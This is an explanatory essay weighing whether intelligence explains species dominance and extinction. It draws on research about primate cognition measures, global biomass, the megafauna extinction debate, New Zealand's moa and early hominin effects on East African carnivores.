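# Does intelligence decide which species dominate and which die out?

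## What do cognitive capability, ecological dominance and extinction risk mean?

Humans learn, plan and solve new problems better than any other species, and many animal species have died out since people spread across the Earth. Palaeontologists, ecologists and anthropologists study whether human intelligence explains those losses, and why some animals thrive beside people while others vanish. Their answers depend heavily on how they define intelligence, dominance and extinction risk.

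Comparing gorillas with brown rats casts doubt on the simple versions of two ideas, that a good brain protects an animal from humans and that human intelligence lets people remove any species they dislike. Gorillas have the largest brains of any living primate except humans, and the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which keeps the standard register of threatened species, lists both gorilla species as Critically Endangered. Few people want gorillas gone, and many pay to keep them alive. People poison and trap brown rats in cities around the world, yet the rats prosper. *Biotic and abiotic factors predicting the global distribution and population density of an invasive large mammal*, a study of wild pigs, lists the brown rat among the few species that live on nearly every continent and on oceanic islands. One comparison settles little, however, because gorillas and rats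 also differ in size, diet, range and rate of breeding.

### How researchers compare cognition

Cognitive capability here means how well an animal learns, solves new problems, plans and learns from others. Nobody can measure all of that directly in thousands of species, so researchers use indirect measures.

The simplest is the size of the brain, or the volume of the braincase, which a fossil skull preserves. Its drawback is that big bodies carry big brains: elephants and whales outdo humans on this measure. Relative brain size corrects for that by comparing an animal's brain with the one expected for its body mass. Peñaherrera-Aguirre, Sarraf and colleagues (2023), in *The ten-million-year explosion*, use a common form of it, the encephalization quotient:

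EQ = braincase volume in cm³ ÷ (0.127 × body mass in grams^0.729)

A 65 kg person has an expected brain volume of about 410 cm³ and an actual volume of about 1,350 cm³, which gives a quotient of 3.3. A 120 kg gorilla with a braincase of 490 cm³ has a quotient of about 0.8. Depending on the formula, the gorilla either ranks second to humans among living primates or has a slightly smaller brain than expected for its body size.

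Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues found that brain volume predicted scores for general ability better than the quotient did across 68 living non-human primate species. The standardised coefficient was 0.55 for brain volume and 0.26 for the quotient, and the quotient's effect just missed the usual threshold of statistical significance. This is a reason to distrust relative brain size among primates, but it doesn't prove the measure useless. Studies of birds and of mammals in general still use it because body mass varies so much among them.

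The ability score comes from counting what animals do in the wild. Reader, Hager and Laland searched more than 4,000 publications for reports of five kinds of behaviour in primates: using tools, getting at hidden or enclosed food, inventing new solutions, learning from others and deceiving others. Scientists report more behaviours in species they study more, so the method estimates how many reports a given amount of research should produce and scores each species by how far it is above or below that number. Species that score high on one behaviour tend to score high on the others, and a single factor, which researchers call G, accounts for 65% of the variation among species.

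Chimpanzees score 1.24 standard deviations above the sample average on this scale, and western gorillas score 0.02. Gorillas live largely on leaves, stems and fruit that they can pick by hand, so observers have little tool use to count. The scores are also noisy. Yellow baboons and Guinea baboons belong to the same genus and have brains of nearly equal size, but the yellow baboon scores −0.76, close to the bottom of the list, while the Guinea baboon scores 0.74, second only to the chimpanzee among living non-human primates. Sparse counts or the correction for research effort seem more likely to explain so wide a gap than a real difference in ability.

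Laboratory results, unlike field reports, don't depend on who happened to be watching. In one test, the Transfer Index, an animal learns which of two objects hides a reward, and the experimenter then moves the reward to the other object to see how fast the animal gives up the old habit. Beran, Gibson and Rumbaugh used it to compare 116 individuals from 12 genera of primates. Scores rose with brain size (a rank correlation of 0.83) and slightly more steadily with body size (0.87), so the test could not separate the effects of the two. Tests that every species passes, or that none does, also hide real differences. Great apes generally outperform other primates in the laboratory, although gorillas have an ordinary score in the field. The field scores correlate only moderately (0.48) with one large ranking from laboratory tasks.

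Single tests sometimes reveal abilities in animals that would rank low on brain size alone. *What's so great about human intelligence?* (Gregg, 2022) describes crows that become nervous when a stick pokes out of a hole in a wall, unless they have first seen a person go behind the wall. The crows appear to infer a hidden cause. But a test of crows and a count of primate tool use have no shared unit, and the primate scale does not cover rats, pigeons or cockroaches. It is reasonable to judge a gorilla cleverer than a rat, but that judgement draws on many kinds of evidence rather than a single scale.

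Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues inferred the human score on this scale, 5.08, from brain volume alone rather than measuring it. The same procedure gives Neanderthals a higher score, 5.31, because their brains were slightly larger. Since the human score is calculated only from brain volume, it isn't independent evidence that brains made humans powerful.

### Numbers, resources and power

A species can dominate by having a large population or total biomass, by taking a large share of the available resources, or by determining what happens to other species. People often switch between these meanings, even though species rank differently under each.

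Humans are far from dominant by number of individuals. In *The abundance, biomass, and distribution of ants on Earth*, Schultheiss, Nooten and colleagues (2022) estimate that about 20 quadrillion ants are alive at any time, or some 2.5 million for every person. Mites and springtails far outnumber even ants. In *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods*, Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues (2023) calculate that they make up most of the ten million trillion arthropods (insects, mites and their relatives) in the soil.

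Biomass is the total mass of living matter in a group, so it can be used to compare groups whose members differ greatly in size, such as mites and whales. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) estimates the biomass of all life in tonnes of carbon, so that the water in bodies does not distort the comparison. *The global biomass of wild mammals* (Greenspoon, Krieger and colleagues, 2023) gives a more detailed estimate for mammals in wet weight, which includes water. Dividing wet weight by six converts it roughly to carbon. The table puts the results on one scale.

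| Group | Million tonnes of carbon | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Livestock | 105 | Greenspoon and colleagues, converted |
| Humans | 65 | Greenspoon and colleagues, converted |
| Antarctic krill (one species) | 50 | Bar-On and colleagues |
| Ants (all species) | 12 | Schultheiss and colleagues |
| Wild marine mammals | 6.5 | Greenspoon and colleagues, converted |
| Wild land mammals | 3.7 | Greenspoon and colleagues, converted |
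| Wild birds | 2 | Bar-On and colleagues |

Humans weigh about eighteen times as much as all wild land mammals together. But cattle outweigh humans, at 420 million tonnes of wet weight against 390 million, and one species of krill comes close. Greenspoon and colleagues left black rats, brown rats and house mice out of the wild total because these animals live so densely around people.

The estimates are rough, and some are in dispute. Santini and colleagues multiplied local densities of wild mammals by the size of each species' range and got 55 million tonnes for just 158 species, far above the 22 million that Greenspoon's team had estimated for all wild land mammals. Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Reply to Santini et al*, make the good objection that researchers tend to count animals where they are common, and that Santini's method implies that eastern grey kangaroos outnumber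 Australians 20 to 1. Even if the 22 million figure were ten times too low, humans would still outweigh wild land mammals.

The ant figure is less certain. Fayle and Klimes (2022), in *Improving estimates of global ant biomass and abundance*, think it is probably too low, because sampling from the ground misses most ants in the treetops. At one site in Borneo, a survey of all layers of the canopy found 806 ants per square metre, whereas ground-based sampling found 40. But ant researchers may prefer to sample undisturbed habitats, which would push the estimate up. Schultheiss and colleagues also say that ants outweigh wild birds and mammals combined. That was true with the 2018 figure for mammals, but with the 2023 figure the two totals are about equal.

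Ranking species by resource use gives yet another order. Bar-On and colleagues put the world's crops at about 10 billion tonnes of carbon, more than 150 times the mass of all humans, though only 2% of all plant matter. They also estimate that total plant mass has roughly halved since before civilisation. By that standard humans are exceptional. Yet animals with tiny brains also consume on a huge scale. The lower figure in *An estimated 400–800 million tons of prey are annually killed by the global spider community* matches the body weight of all living humans. A species' activity can also be measured by movement. Milo (2025) finds that humans move about 40 times as much biomass as all wild birds, land arthropods and wild land mammals combined, but less than marine animals do.

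None of these quantities measures a species' power over the fate of others. Krill nearly match humans in total mass but do not determine whether humans survive. Cattle outweigh humans because humans breed them, and few would remain if people stopped. Industrial whaling, by contrast, cut the blue whale population to less than a tenth of its former size, according to an estimate cited by Greenspoon and colleagues. One test of this kind of dominance is how many other species would increase, decline or die out if the species disappeared. Ants would rank high on this test because they move soil, spread seeds and prey on other animals across most of the land surface. Humans differ in that they can also choose to harm or help a particular species.

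Changes in the mass of mammals show how fast that power has grown. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (Greenspoon et al., 2025) estimates that wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly as much as humans and their domestic mammals together. The wild total has since fallen by more than half, while the human and domestic total has risen to about 1,100 million tonnes.

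### What counts as being at risk

The IUCN's Red List sorts species by their risk of extinction. Its categories run from Least Concern through Near Threatened, Vulnerable, Endangered, Critically Endangered and Extinct in the Wild to Extinct. Species that are Extinct in the Wild survive only in captivity, in cultivation or well outside their old range. The list classes species with too little information to assess as Data Deficient. Conservationists call Vulnerable, Endangered and Critically Endangered species "threatened".

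To enter one of those threatened categories, a species needs to meet only one of five criteria, which concern rapid decline, a small range, a small and falling population, a very small population, and a calculated probability of extinction. These are the usual thresholds for three of them:

| Criterion | Vulnerable | Endangered | Critically Endangered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline over ten years or three generations, whichever is longer | 30% | 50% | 80% |
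| Very small population, in mature individuals | under 1,000 | under 250 | under 50 |
| Calculated chance of extinction | 10% in 100 years | 20% in 20 years or five generations | 50% in ten years or three generations |

A common animal in steep decline can therefore rank as more threatened than a rare one with a stable population. The blue whale is Endangered because whaling reduced its population so much, although tens of thousands remain.

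A small population can die out by chance, even after the original threat has stopped. Suppose the birth rate is 10% higher than the death rate, and each animal's survival and breeding are independent of the others'. The chance of eventual extinction is then (1/1.1)^N, where N is the starting number of animals. That is 39% for ten animals and below one in ten thousand for a hundred. There is also a one-in-sixteen chance that five surviving animals are all male or all female.

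Real populations are less safe than this arithmetic suggests, because one hard winter, fire or epidemic can hit every animal in a small area at once. Relatives also end up breeding with each other, which lowers the survival of their young, and in thinly spread species some individuals may never find mates. Each loss makes the next more likely. So what reduced a species to thirty animals may not be what kills the last of them, which makes it harder to say what caused an extinction.

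Counts of extinct species also miss much of the damage. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* finds that the total mass of wild marine mammals has fallen by about 70% since the 1850s, while only about 2% of their species have died out. The Weizmann Institute notes in its account of this research that a species can become too scarce to play its former role in nature long before it dies out.

### Whose intelligence, and what kind of survival

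The claim that intelligence drives extinction can refer to the intelligence of the species that does the harm, the intelligence of its victim, or the gap between them. Each version needs different evidence. Testing whether more intelligent species do more harm requires comparing humans with other harmful species, including some that barely learn at all. Comparing the animals that humans have encountered can test whether more intelligent victims fare better, because the species doing the harm is the same in every case.

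The gap in ability between destroyer and victim is harder to isolate. In records of recent extinctions the destroyer is nearly always human, so the gap is a constant minus the victim's ability. Any pattern in the gap is therefore the reverse of the pattern in the victims' ability, and no statistical method can separate the two. Only cases with different destroyers, or with a victim close to human ability, can do that. Gorillas and rats are at least evidence against the simplest version, in which a wider gap means a worse fate, because rats are further from humans in ability on any plausible ranking and are much safer than gorillas.

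Being able to destroy a species is also different from doing it. Humans could presumably wipe out domestic cattle within a few years, but instead keep them in greater numbers than any other large mammal. They have tried hard to get rid of rats in many places and have often failed. A list of surviving species would include both animals without showing that cattle survive because people want them and rats survive despite people's efforts to remove them.

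Finally, a species may survive without having much control over its own future. Cattle have persisted in enormous numbers, but people decide where they live, which of them breed and when they die. Gorillas keep more of their own way of life, but humans now largely decide whether any forest remains for them to live in. Gregg argues that human-like thinking is no great evolutionary achievement, because most animals get by without it and because it has given humans the means to ruin themselves. This has some force as a point about persistence, since cockroaches survive without understanding causes, but it doesn't address control.

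## Did humans cause the extinctions that followed their spread?

Most of the world's largest land animals died out within about the last 50,000 years. Mammoths, ground sloths, sabre-toothed cats and giant relatives of the wombat disappeared in what palaeontologists call the late Quaternary extinctions. If people caused these extinctions, they could wipe out other species long before they had cities or guns. Researchers have argued for more than 200 years about whether people or a changing climate caused the extinctions, and they still disagree.

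### Large animals, lost at different times

The species that died out were overwhelmingly large animals. Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues (2024), in *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions*, count 57 species of megaherbivores, meaning plant-eating land mammals whose adults weigh at least a tonne on average. Only 11 survived to the year 1000: three elephants, four rhinoceroses, the hippopotamus, the giraffe and two wild relatives of cattle. Very few mammal species weighing 1 to 9 kg died out. Few plants, insects or small vertebrates did either, except for species that depended on large animals, such as some dung beetles and scavenging birds. No other extinction in the past 66 million years was so heavily concentrated among large animals.

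The severity of the extinctions varied greatly by region. Sub-Saharan Africa and southern Asia had moderate losses, although Africa lost an elephant, a giant buffalo and a giant warthog. Northern Eurasia lost more. The Americas lost all their elephant relatives, ground sloths and native horses. Australia lost nearly all its megafauna, or large animals, which some studies define as those weighing at least 10 kg and others as those weighing at least 44 or 45 kg.

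The dates are just as uneven, as this selection from Svenning and colleagues shows.

| Region | Main period of losses, in years ago |
|---|---|
| Australia and New Guinea | 60,000–40,000 |
| Japan | 25,000–16,000 |
| North and South America | from 20,000–15,000, with some species lasting until 7,000–5,000 |
| Sardinia | about 7,500 |
| Antilles | about 4,000 |
| Madagascar | about 1,000 |
| New Zealand | about 600 |

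The spread of people fits the sequence of extinctions better than a comet or a single cold spell, neither of which can explain losses over such a long time. Svenning and colleagues report that, wherever *Homo sapiens* was the first hominin to arrive, the well-dated extinctions fall around or after that arrival. (Hominins are the species on the human branch since its split from the chimpanzee branch.)

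### Testing human history against climate

The climate was also changing through much of this period, so a rough match in dates could be a coincidence. Sandom, Faurby and colleagues (2014), in *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change*, compared the two explanations across 229 regions, most of them countries or parts of large countries. For each region, they calculated the share of its mammal species weighing 10 kg or more that disappeared, either worldwide or from that continent, between 132,000 and 1,000 years ago. They counted 177 lost species in all.

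They then measured how much each region's temperature and rainfall had changed between the coldest part of the last ice age, about 21,000 years ago, and today, and how fast animals would have had to move to stay in the same conditions. They also sorted the regions into three groups by human history: sub-Saharan Africa, where hominins evolved; the parts of Eurasia where earlier hominins such as Neanderthals had lived, together with the neighboring far north; and the lands where *Homo sapiens* was the first hominin to arrive, chiefly Australia and the Americas.

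Human history alone accounted for 64% of the variation between regions in large mammal losses, while the best combination of climate measures accounted for 20%. A model that included both was only slightly better than one with human history alone. No region of sub-Saharan Africa lost more than 13% of its large mammals, whereas Uruguay lost 78%. California lost 53% even though its climate and vegetation had changed relatively little.

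Losses rose with temperature change only in Eurasia. This fits poorly with the idea that a harsh climate weakened the animals and hunters then killed them off, because the link with temperature should have been clearest in the Americas and Australia, where the animals had no experience of people. Sandom and colleagues suggest instead that cold had kept earlier hominins out of northern Eurasia, leaving large animals a refuge there until modern humans came.

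The 229 regions are not fully independent, because neighbouring regions share many species and much of their past. The comparison therefore depends heavily on a few large land masses. Sandom and colleagues corrected for the similarity between neighbours, and the effect of human history remained. But this kind of correction cannot rule out some other difference between Africa and the Americas as the cause. Svenning and colleagues mention two possible differences. Slow-moving animals may have been more common outside Africa and Eurasia, and disease may have held human numbers down where hominins had lived for a long time.

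In *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna*, Bergman, Pedersen and colleagues (2023) estimated the past population sizes of 139 surviving species of large mammals from the genome of one animal per species. A mammal has two copies of most of its DNA, one from each parent. The larger the population, the longer ago the two copies of a stretch of DNA usually last shared an ancestor, and the more they differ. Different stretches have shared ancestors of different ages, so a single genome holds a rough record of population size going back hundreds of thousands of years. The method estimates "effective" population size, the size of an idealised breeding population with the same genetic variation, which is usually well below the actual number of animals.

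Populations declined in 91% of the species, and the larger species declined most. In the model, populations fell by an average of about 3% across all species between one million and 50,000 years ago, and have fallen by a further 89% or so since then.

Bergman and colleagues tried to predict this collapse from climate. They fitted a model to each species' numbers between 742,000 and 100,000 years ago, using temperature and rainfall, and applied it to the last 100,000 years. It did well for the first 25,000 of those years and then got steadily worse, because the real populations dropped far below its predictions. When they compared 32 models over the whole period, the best one used only the date humans arrived, after which the population declined at a gradually accelerating rate.

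These genomes can't settle every dispute about timing. The comparison with climate uses windows of 25,000 years, far too wide to detect the effect of the Younger Dryas, a cold spell that began about 12,900 years ago and lasted some 1,600 years. In the Americas, the decline also started before the earliest known arrival of people. Bergman and colleagues say that the cooling climate may have started the decline and people continued it, or that people may have arrived earlier than the known sites suggest. Also, if a population splits into isolated groups, its genomes can make its size seem to have changed when it hasn't. Bergman and colleagues answer that 139 very different species are unlikely to have all split up at about the same time.

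The two studies use different kinds of evidence, which makes their agreement more convincing. But Svenning co-authored both of them and the 2024 synthesis, so the three papers aren't independent of one another.

### Why earlier ice ages matter

The synthesis by Svenning and colleagues adds a non-statistical argument. The world has gone through deep ice ages and warm intervals repeatedly over roughly the last million years, but only the latest cycle brought a worldwide loss of large animals. Several earlier glaciations were colder or had larger ice sheets, and abrupt temperature swings were common in them too. Elephants and their relatives lived continuously in Europe for 18 million years and in North America for 16 million, then vanished from both. Earlier climate shifts did cause extinctions among trees in Europe and molluscs in the Atlantic, but most large mammals survived them.

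A climate explanation therefore has to account for what was different the last time, and the obvious difference is people. This doesn't prove that people were the only cause, since a drought or cold spell may have affected when a particular herd died out. But if the same species had survived comparable conditions many times without people, people were probably necessary for the extinctions, even where they weren't sufficient.

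Other evidence supports the same conclusion. Many of the lost species ate a wide range of plants and lived in several climates. Mastodons, extinct relatives of elephants, matured at younger and younger ages during their last thousand years, according to growth records in their tusks. Starving animals would be expected to mature later. The plants mastodons ate still grow in the same regions. Horses died out in North America but have done well there since people brought them back.

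Researchers can also track the number of large plant-eaters over time by counting the spores of fungi that grow on dung. In eastern North America the spores became scarce between about 14,000 and 13,000 years ago, before the Younger Dryas began. In north-eastern Australia they declined about 41,000 years ago, when the climate was fairly steady.

Svenning and colleagues conclude that climate had no substantial role, but they reject the "blitzkrieg" version of the human explanation, in which hunters swept across a continent and killed off its large animals within a few centuries. Sites in South America where people killed megafauna span about 10,000 years, and some mammoths survived on the mainland of Siberia and North America until the middle of the present warm period. They also admit that the link between humans and the extinctions is clearer than the mechanism. Hunting explains the loss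 of mainly large animals better than fire, disease or introduced dogs do, because large animals generally breed slowly, but no kill sites have been found so far in Australia or New Guinea.

### The case for climate

The case that climate caused the extinctions is strongest in North America, where 37 genera of large mammals had disappeared by the end of the last ice age. According to *The overkill model and its impact on environmental research*, researchers mostly blamed the warming climate until the 1960s because they had little evidence that people and these animals had lived at the same time. Radiocarbon dating then showed that people had arrived before the animals died out, and Paul Martin proposed that human hunting had wiped them out, an idea that became known as overkill.

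Stewart, Carleton and Groucutt (2021) bring together critics' serious objections to the claim that humans caused the extinctions in *Climate change, not human population growth, correlates with Late Quaternary megafauna declines*. Kill sites are scarce. The latest known fossils of some species predate the arrival of people, and those of others postdate it by thousands of years. Bison were losing genetic diversity before people came, and several surviving mammals became smaller. Some birds and reptiles also died out, as did a species of spruce, which hunting would not explain. On this view, the loss of the large mammals was part of a long reorganisation of plant and animal life in which people played a marginal role at most.

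Stewart and colleagues also tested whether hunting by a growing human population caused the declines. If it did, the animals should have become scarcer as people became more numerous. Nobody can count either population directly, so researchers use the number of radiocarbon-dated remains from each period as a rough substitute. Broughton and Weitzel (2018) had already done this for North America in *Population reconstructions for humans and megafauna suggest mixed causes*, and found that hunting seemed to explain three cases and climate five.

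They got that result by adding together the probability curves of all the dates. Stewart and colleagues object that such a sum mixes up the number of remains with the uncertainty about the age of each one. Using the same data, they generated many possible sequences of remains, each consistent with the uncertainty in the dates, and compared every sequence with the number of human dates and with a temperature record from Greenland ice. They found no relationship between human and animal numbers from 15,000 to 11,700 years ago, in any species or region. Animal numbers did fall when the climate cooled, and this pattern held when they extended the climate analysis to cover 20,000 to 10,000 years ago.

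Pelton and colleagues challenged the data behind this result. They said some of the "human" dates might have nothing to do with people, and a few sites with many dates might distort the animal record. They also pointed out that bones decay, so fewer survive from older periods. Because those periods were also colder, decay alone could make it look as if fewer animals lived in cold periods.

In their published reply, *Reply to*, Stewart, Carleton and Groucutt (2022) removed the doubtful dates, reran the analysis on a shorter period that included a marked warming as well as a cooling, and got the same results. They agreed that the data have serious limitations and that future work should model the trend over time explicitly, and said that larger datasets could change the conclusion again.

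Their study is good evidence against the simple idea that a booming human population wiped out the animals, but weaker evidence about human causation in general. A small and fairly steady number of hunters could wear down a slow-breeding species without producing a correlation between the two sets of dates. Animal numbers can also rise and fall with temperature for a long time without the species dying out, as they presumably did through earlier ice ages. Stewart and colleagues allow that humans may have contributed indirectly to a decline that climate had already started.

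The case for climate is sometimes much stronger for a single species than for the continent as a whole. In *Micro Methods for Megafauna*, Swift, Bunce and colleagues (2019) describe how more precise radiocarbon dating moved the western camel's disappearance from Beringia, the land that once joined Siberia to Alaska, from a much later date back to around 50,000 years ago. That is some 30,000 years before the date they give for people in the area, so people can't have caused that local loss. Bison, moose and wapiti became more common in Alaska and the Yukon before and during human settlement, while horses and mammoths declined. Swift and colleagues see little reason to expect one cause for every species, and they think many large comparisons rely on poor dates.

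### Why researchers still disagree

Views on what caused the extinctions differ markedly by discipline. *The state of the late Quaternary megafauna extinction debate* (2025) systematically reviews 360 papers published between 1959 and 2024. Across the whole sample, 23% of papers attribute the extinctions mainly to people, 23% to climate and 20% to a mixture, while a third name no main cause. In ecology, 36% attribute them mainly to people and 17% to climate. In Quaternary science, which studies the geology and climate of the last 2.6 million years, the figures are 15% and 31%. In archaeology, 58% of papers name no main cause.

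Findings also vary with a study's scale and region. The great majority of global comparisons attribute the extinctions to people, as do nearly all studies of islands. Studies of Eurasia and the Arctic more often attribute them to climate, and those of Australia and the Americas are divided fairly evenly between people, climate and both. The reviewers reject the suggestion by Svenning and colleagues that researchers are close to agreement. But the reviewers have ties to one side of the dispute, since the online repository for their data carries Carleton's name.

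Part of the disagreement comes from what each field treats as good evidence. Ecologists often combine hundreds of species in one analysis and look for a pattern that holds across continents. Archaeologists and Quaternary scientists work with the individual bones and dates, and they know that some of this evidence is poor. About a third of Australia's extinct megafauna species have no direct dates, and the review cites the archaeologist David Meltzer on the same problem for several North American species.

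Meltzer and others also argue that the lack of direct evidence of hunting undermines the case for overkill. Defenders reply that most bones decay, that the hunters were few, and that the extinct species have about as many known kill sites as one would expect, given the number for species that survived. Despite decades of work, the two sides haven't agreed on how many kill sites overkill should have left.

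Counting papers measures researchers' opinions, and a whole field can be wrong. Still, the two camps may disagree less than they seem to. Comparing continents can reveal a cause that isn't visible at any one site, because a site may have only a few datable bones. People are the best explanation for most of the extinctions, given the global pattern and the fact that the animals had survived earlier ice ages. The local evidence is too thin to support that conclusion for every species, and in a few cases, such as the Beringian camel, it suggests another cause.

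### How few hunters would it take?

A simple calculation shows that small bands with spears wouldn't have needed to kill many animals at once to wipe out a species spread over a continent. The numbers used here are illustrative.

Suppose a herd of 10,000 can grow by 5% a year, and hunters kill 8% of it each year. The herd then shrinks by 3% a year. After *t* years its size is

10,000 × 0.97^t

The herd drops below 5,000 after 23 years and below 100 after about 150. In the first year the hunters take 800 animals, which a hundred hunters could do with eight kills each. If they had taken fewer than 500, the herd would have grown. So about three extra kills per hunter per year are enough to wipe out a herd that would otherwise last indefinitely.

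The calculation assumes that hunters always kill the same share of the herd, so they kill fewer animals as it shrinks. If they kept killing 800 a year, the herd would be gone in about 20 years. Real hunters might also switch to other prey when an animal became scarce, and the remaining animals might breed faster because each had more food. Either change could save the herd. But hunters who live mainly on common prey can keep killing a rare animal whenever they meet one.

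A decline of this kind would be very hard to detect in the fossil record. Stewart and colleagues point out in their reply to Pelton that radiocarbon dates from the end of the last ice age commonly have uncertainties of centuries. A herd that took 150 years to disappear would therefore seem to vanish instantly. The decline could still take thousands of years across a whole continent, because people would reach some herds much later than others.

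### The moa of New Zealand

Researchers have much better dates for New Zealand. Moa, which were large flightless birds, died out so recently that radiocarbon dates can place their extinction within a particular century. The climate at the time was also mild and steady compared with the upheavals at the end of the ice age.

According to radiocarbon research summarised in *Vital evidence*, Polynesians settled New Zealand in the mid to late thirteenth century, although widespread settlement may have come somewhat later. *Full Mitogenomes in the Critically Endangered Kākāpō*, a genetic study of a flightless parrot, uses a date of about 1280. By the middle of the fifteenth century, about 170 years after that date, moa had gone from the North Island, and the last birds on the South Island died out soon afterwards. If large-scale settlement began only after 1300, moa lived alongside a substantial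 human population for an even shorter time.

Moa populations seem to have been stable until they rapidly went extinct, according to ancient DNA work by Allentoft and colleagues that the 2025 review cites. This removes the possibility, still open in North America, that people merely finished off a species already in decline.

*Origin and timing of New Zealand's earliest domestic chickens* dated the three bones most likely to come from chickens kept before Europeans arrived, and all three were from the early period of European contact. Polynesians took chickens to many other islands, but the paper suggests that the first settlers of New Zealand either brought none or didn't keep them going, because large native animals were plentiful and easy to hunt. Those animals had become scarce by 1773, when Captain Cook introduced chickens, and Māori soon began keeping them.

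Hunting probably wasn't the only pressure. The settlers also cleared a lot of forest, and the kākāpō's range shrank in the same period, probably because of introduced predators as well as hunting. Researchers who study islands almost all blame people, but they disagree about how much of the damage came from hunting and how much from fire and clearance. The moa's extinction is strong evidence that a human society without metal tools or guns could wipe out large animals quickly. It is weaker evidence about the ice-age continents, where people had no gardens and the animals had far more room to retreat.

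The number of settlers is the least certain part of this history. One group of archaeologists takes a surge of radiocarbon dates in the early fourteenth century as a sign of mass migration, but others disagree. *Reconstructing colonization dynamics to establish how human activities transformed island biodiversity* presents a model in which people spread quickly across the North Island and more slowly from the east coast of the South Island to the west. That fits the order in which the moa disappeared, though the modellers say the link between settlement patterns and the bird extinctions is still poorly understood.

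If 200 people had landed in New Zealand in 1280 and their numbers had grown by 2% a year, there would have been about 5,800 by 1450, or one person for every 46 square kilometres. Like the herd of 10,000, these figures are only an illustration, and a larger founding group would have produced a proportionally larger population. But even with five times as many people, New Zealand would have been very thinly populated when the last moa died.

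## Did larger brains or accumulated culture give humans this power?

The settlers who hunted the moa had brains about the size of ours, which is about three times as large as the brains of hominins four million years earlier. If larger brains gave humans the power to wipe out other species, extinctions should have become more common as hominin brains grew. The power may instead have come mainly from cumulative culture, meaning tools and knowledge that people improve over generations until nobody could invent them alone. In that case, the power should have appeared later and should differ between peoples with similar brains.

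### Brain size and the carnivores of East Africa

Faurby, Silvestro and colleagues (2020), in *Brain expansion in early hominins predicts carnivore extinctions in East Africa*, tested the link between brain size and extinctions most directly. They analysed 279 fossil records of 88 carnivore species that lived in East Africa during the past four million years. Only nine of those species still live there. The region once had sabre-toothed cats, bears, and giant otters and civets, as well as more kinds of dogs, cats and hyenas than today.

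The researchers analysed carnivores heavier than 21 kg separately from smaller ones. Large carnivores depend on a few big kills, so a hominin that took their carcasses or hunted the same prey could starve them. Small carnivores eat many small animals, so this competition would hardly affect them.

For each group, the team estimated the extinction rate, which is the number of extinctions to expect per species per million years, and compared different explanations for its changes. In the simplest brain-size model, the rate follows a straight line:

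extinction rate = a + b × average hominin brain volume

Other models replaced brain volume with temperature, rainfall, water deficit or forest cover. Another set included no proposed cause and let the extinction rate jump at whatever dates best fit the fossils. Those models made the test harder, because almost any rising quantity will fit better than a constant rate if extinctions became more frequent.

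The extinction rate for small carnivores showed no sign of change, while the rate for large ones rose sharply. Two models explained the rise well, one using brain volume and the other forest cover. Faurby and colleagues compared models by log Bayes factor, which measures how much better one model predicts the data than another, and treated values below 2 as no real difference. The brain volume and forest cover models outperformed the temperature and rainfall models by more than 10, and the models without a named cause by 4.38 to 6.1.

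The effects of brain growth and forest loss could not be separated using the fossils, because hominin brains grew while East Africa's forests shrank. The R² between the two was 0.87, so either one predicts 87% of the variation in the other. Anything else that changed steadily over the same four million years might have fitted the data about as well.

Faurby and colleagues therefore studied maps of living carnivores. They divided Africa into squares of about 9,000 square kilometres and looked for what predicts the share of each square's carnivore species that weigh more than 21 kg. The share was lower in wetter places and in places under heavier human pressure. Forest cover had a small effect that was negative under one statistical method and positive under the other. When the team applied these relationships to East Africa's past climate and vegetation, the predicted share of large carnivores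 stayed almost constant for four million years, whereas the share in the fossil record fell steadily.

They also checked North America, where forests were shrinking too but hominins were absent for nearly all of this time. Large species' share of carnivores there rose from 34–37% before the Pleistocene, which began 2.58 million years ago, to 42–43% during it. This is a fair argument against forest loss as the cause, although the two continents differed in many other ways.

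The argument from the maps is weaker. Sabre-toothed cats are extinct, so modern maps cannot show how they would have coped with less forest. Human pressure today includes farms, roads and guns, so the absence of lions from farmland is poor evidence of what a small hominin could do to a big cat. The estimated effect of human pressure also shrank by about two-thirds, from −0.29 to −0.09 on a standardised scale, once the analysis allowed for the similarity of neighbouring map squares.

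The timing is also odd. Faurby and colleagues tried models in which brain size began to matter only after a certain point, such as the spread of stone tools. These did worse than the model in which brain size mattered throughout, though in one comparison only slightly. Yet hominins at the start of the period had brains of less than 500 cm³, about the size of a gorilla's, and the oldest known stone tools are only 3.3 million years old. Either hominins with no known stone tools were already harming large carnivores, or the correlation reflects some other change under way throughout the period.

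### Stolen meat, or vanishing prey?

Faurby and colleagues suggest that early hominins harmed carnivores by taking their food. Hominins could have eaten from unguarded carcasses or driven predators off their kills, perhaps by brandishing thorny branches. People in northern Cameroon still take meat from lions. Even if each hominin ate little meat, together they could have taken a lot, because omnivores usually live at higher densities than strict carnivores. American black bears, for example, eat mostly plants but are the most important mammalian predators in some regions.

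Butchered bones give some evidence about how hominins got their meat. Domínguez-Rodrigo, Baquedano and colleagues (2021), in *Early Pleistocene faunivorous hominins were not kleptoparasitic*, studied cut marks on bones from three sites in Olduvai Gorge, Tanzania, where hominins butchered animals 1.84 million years ago. They compared these with marks on modern carcasses that people had cut up with stone tools. Some were whole deer and sheep, and others were warthogs, zebras and wildebeest that lions had already fed on. Stripping a whole carcass leaves marks in places where lions leave no meat to cut.

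Most of the team's classification methods matched the Olduvai bones to the whole carcasses. The match was less clear when the comparison included more varied simulated carcasses, and one method then gave probabilities of only 0.51 to 0.63. Still, the results suggest that these hominins usually reached the meat first, probably by hunting, which counts against theft as their main source of meat at that date. The results don't rule out theft in the preceding two million years, and Faurby and colleagues themselves expect hunting to have become more important as brains and tools developed.

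A more basic objection is that Africa's large animals may have declined for reasons unrelated to hominins. In *The uncertain case for human-driven extinctions prior to Homo sapiens*, Faith, Rowan and colleagues (2020) reviewed claims that earlier hominins caused extinctions in Africa, including carnivore extinctions. They found no compelling evidence for a long history of such effects. They argue that the claims rest on flawed analyses and are even less convincing when long-term environmental changes are considered.

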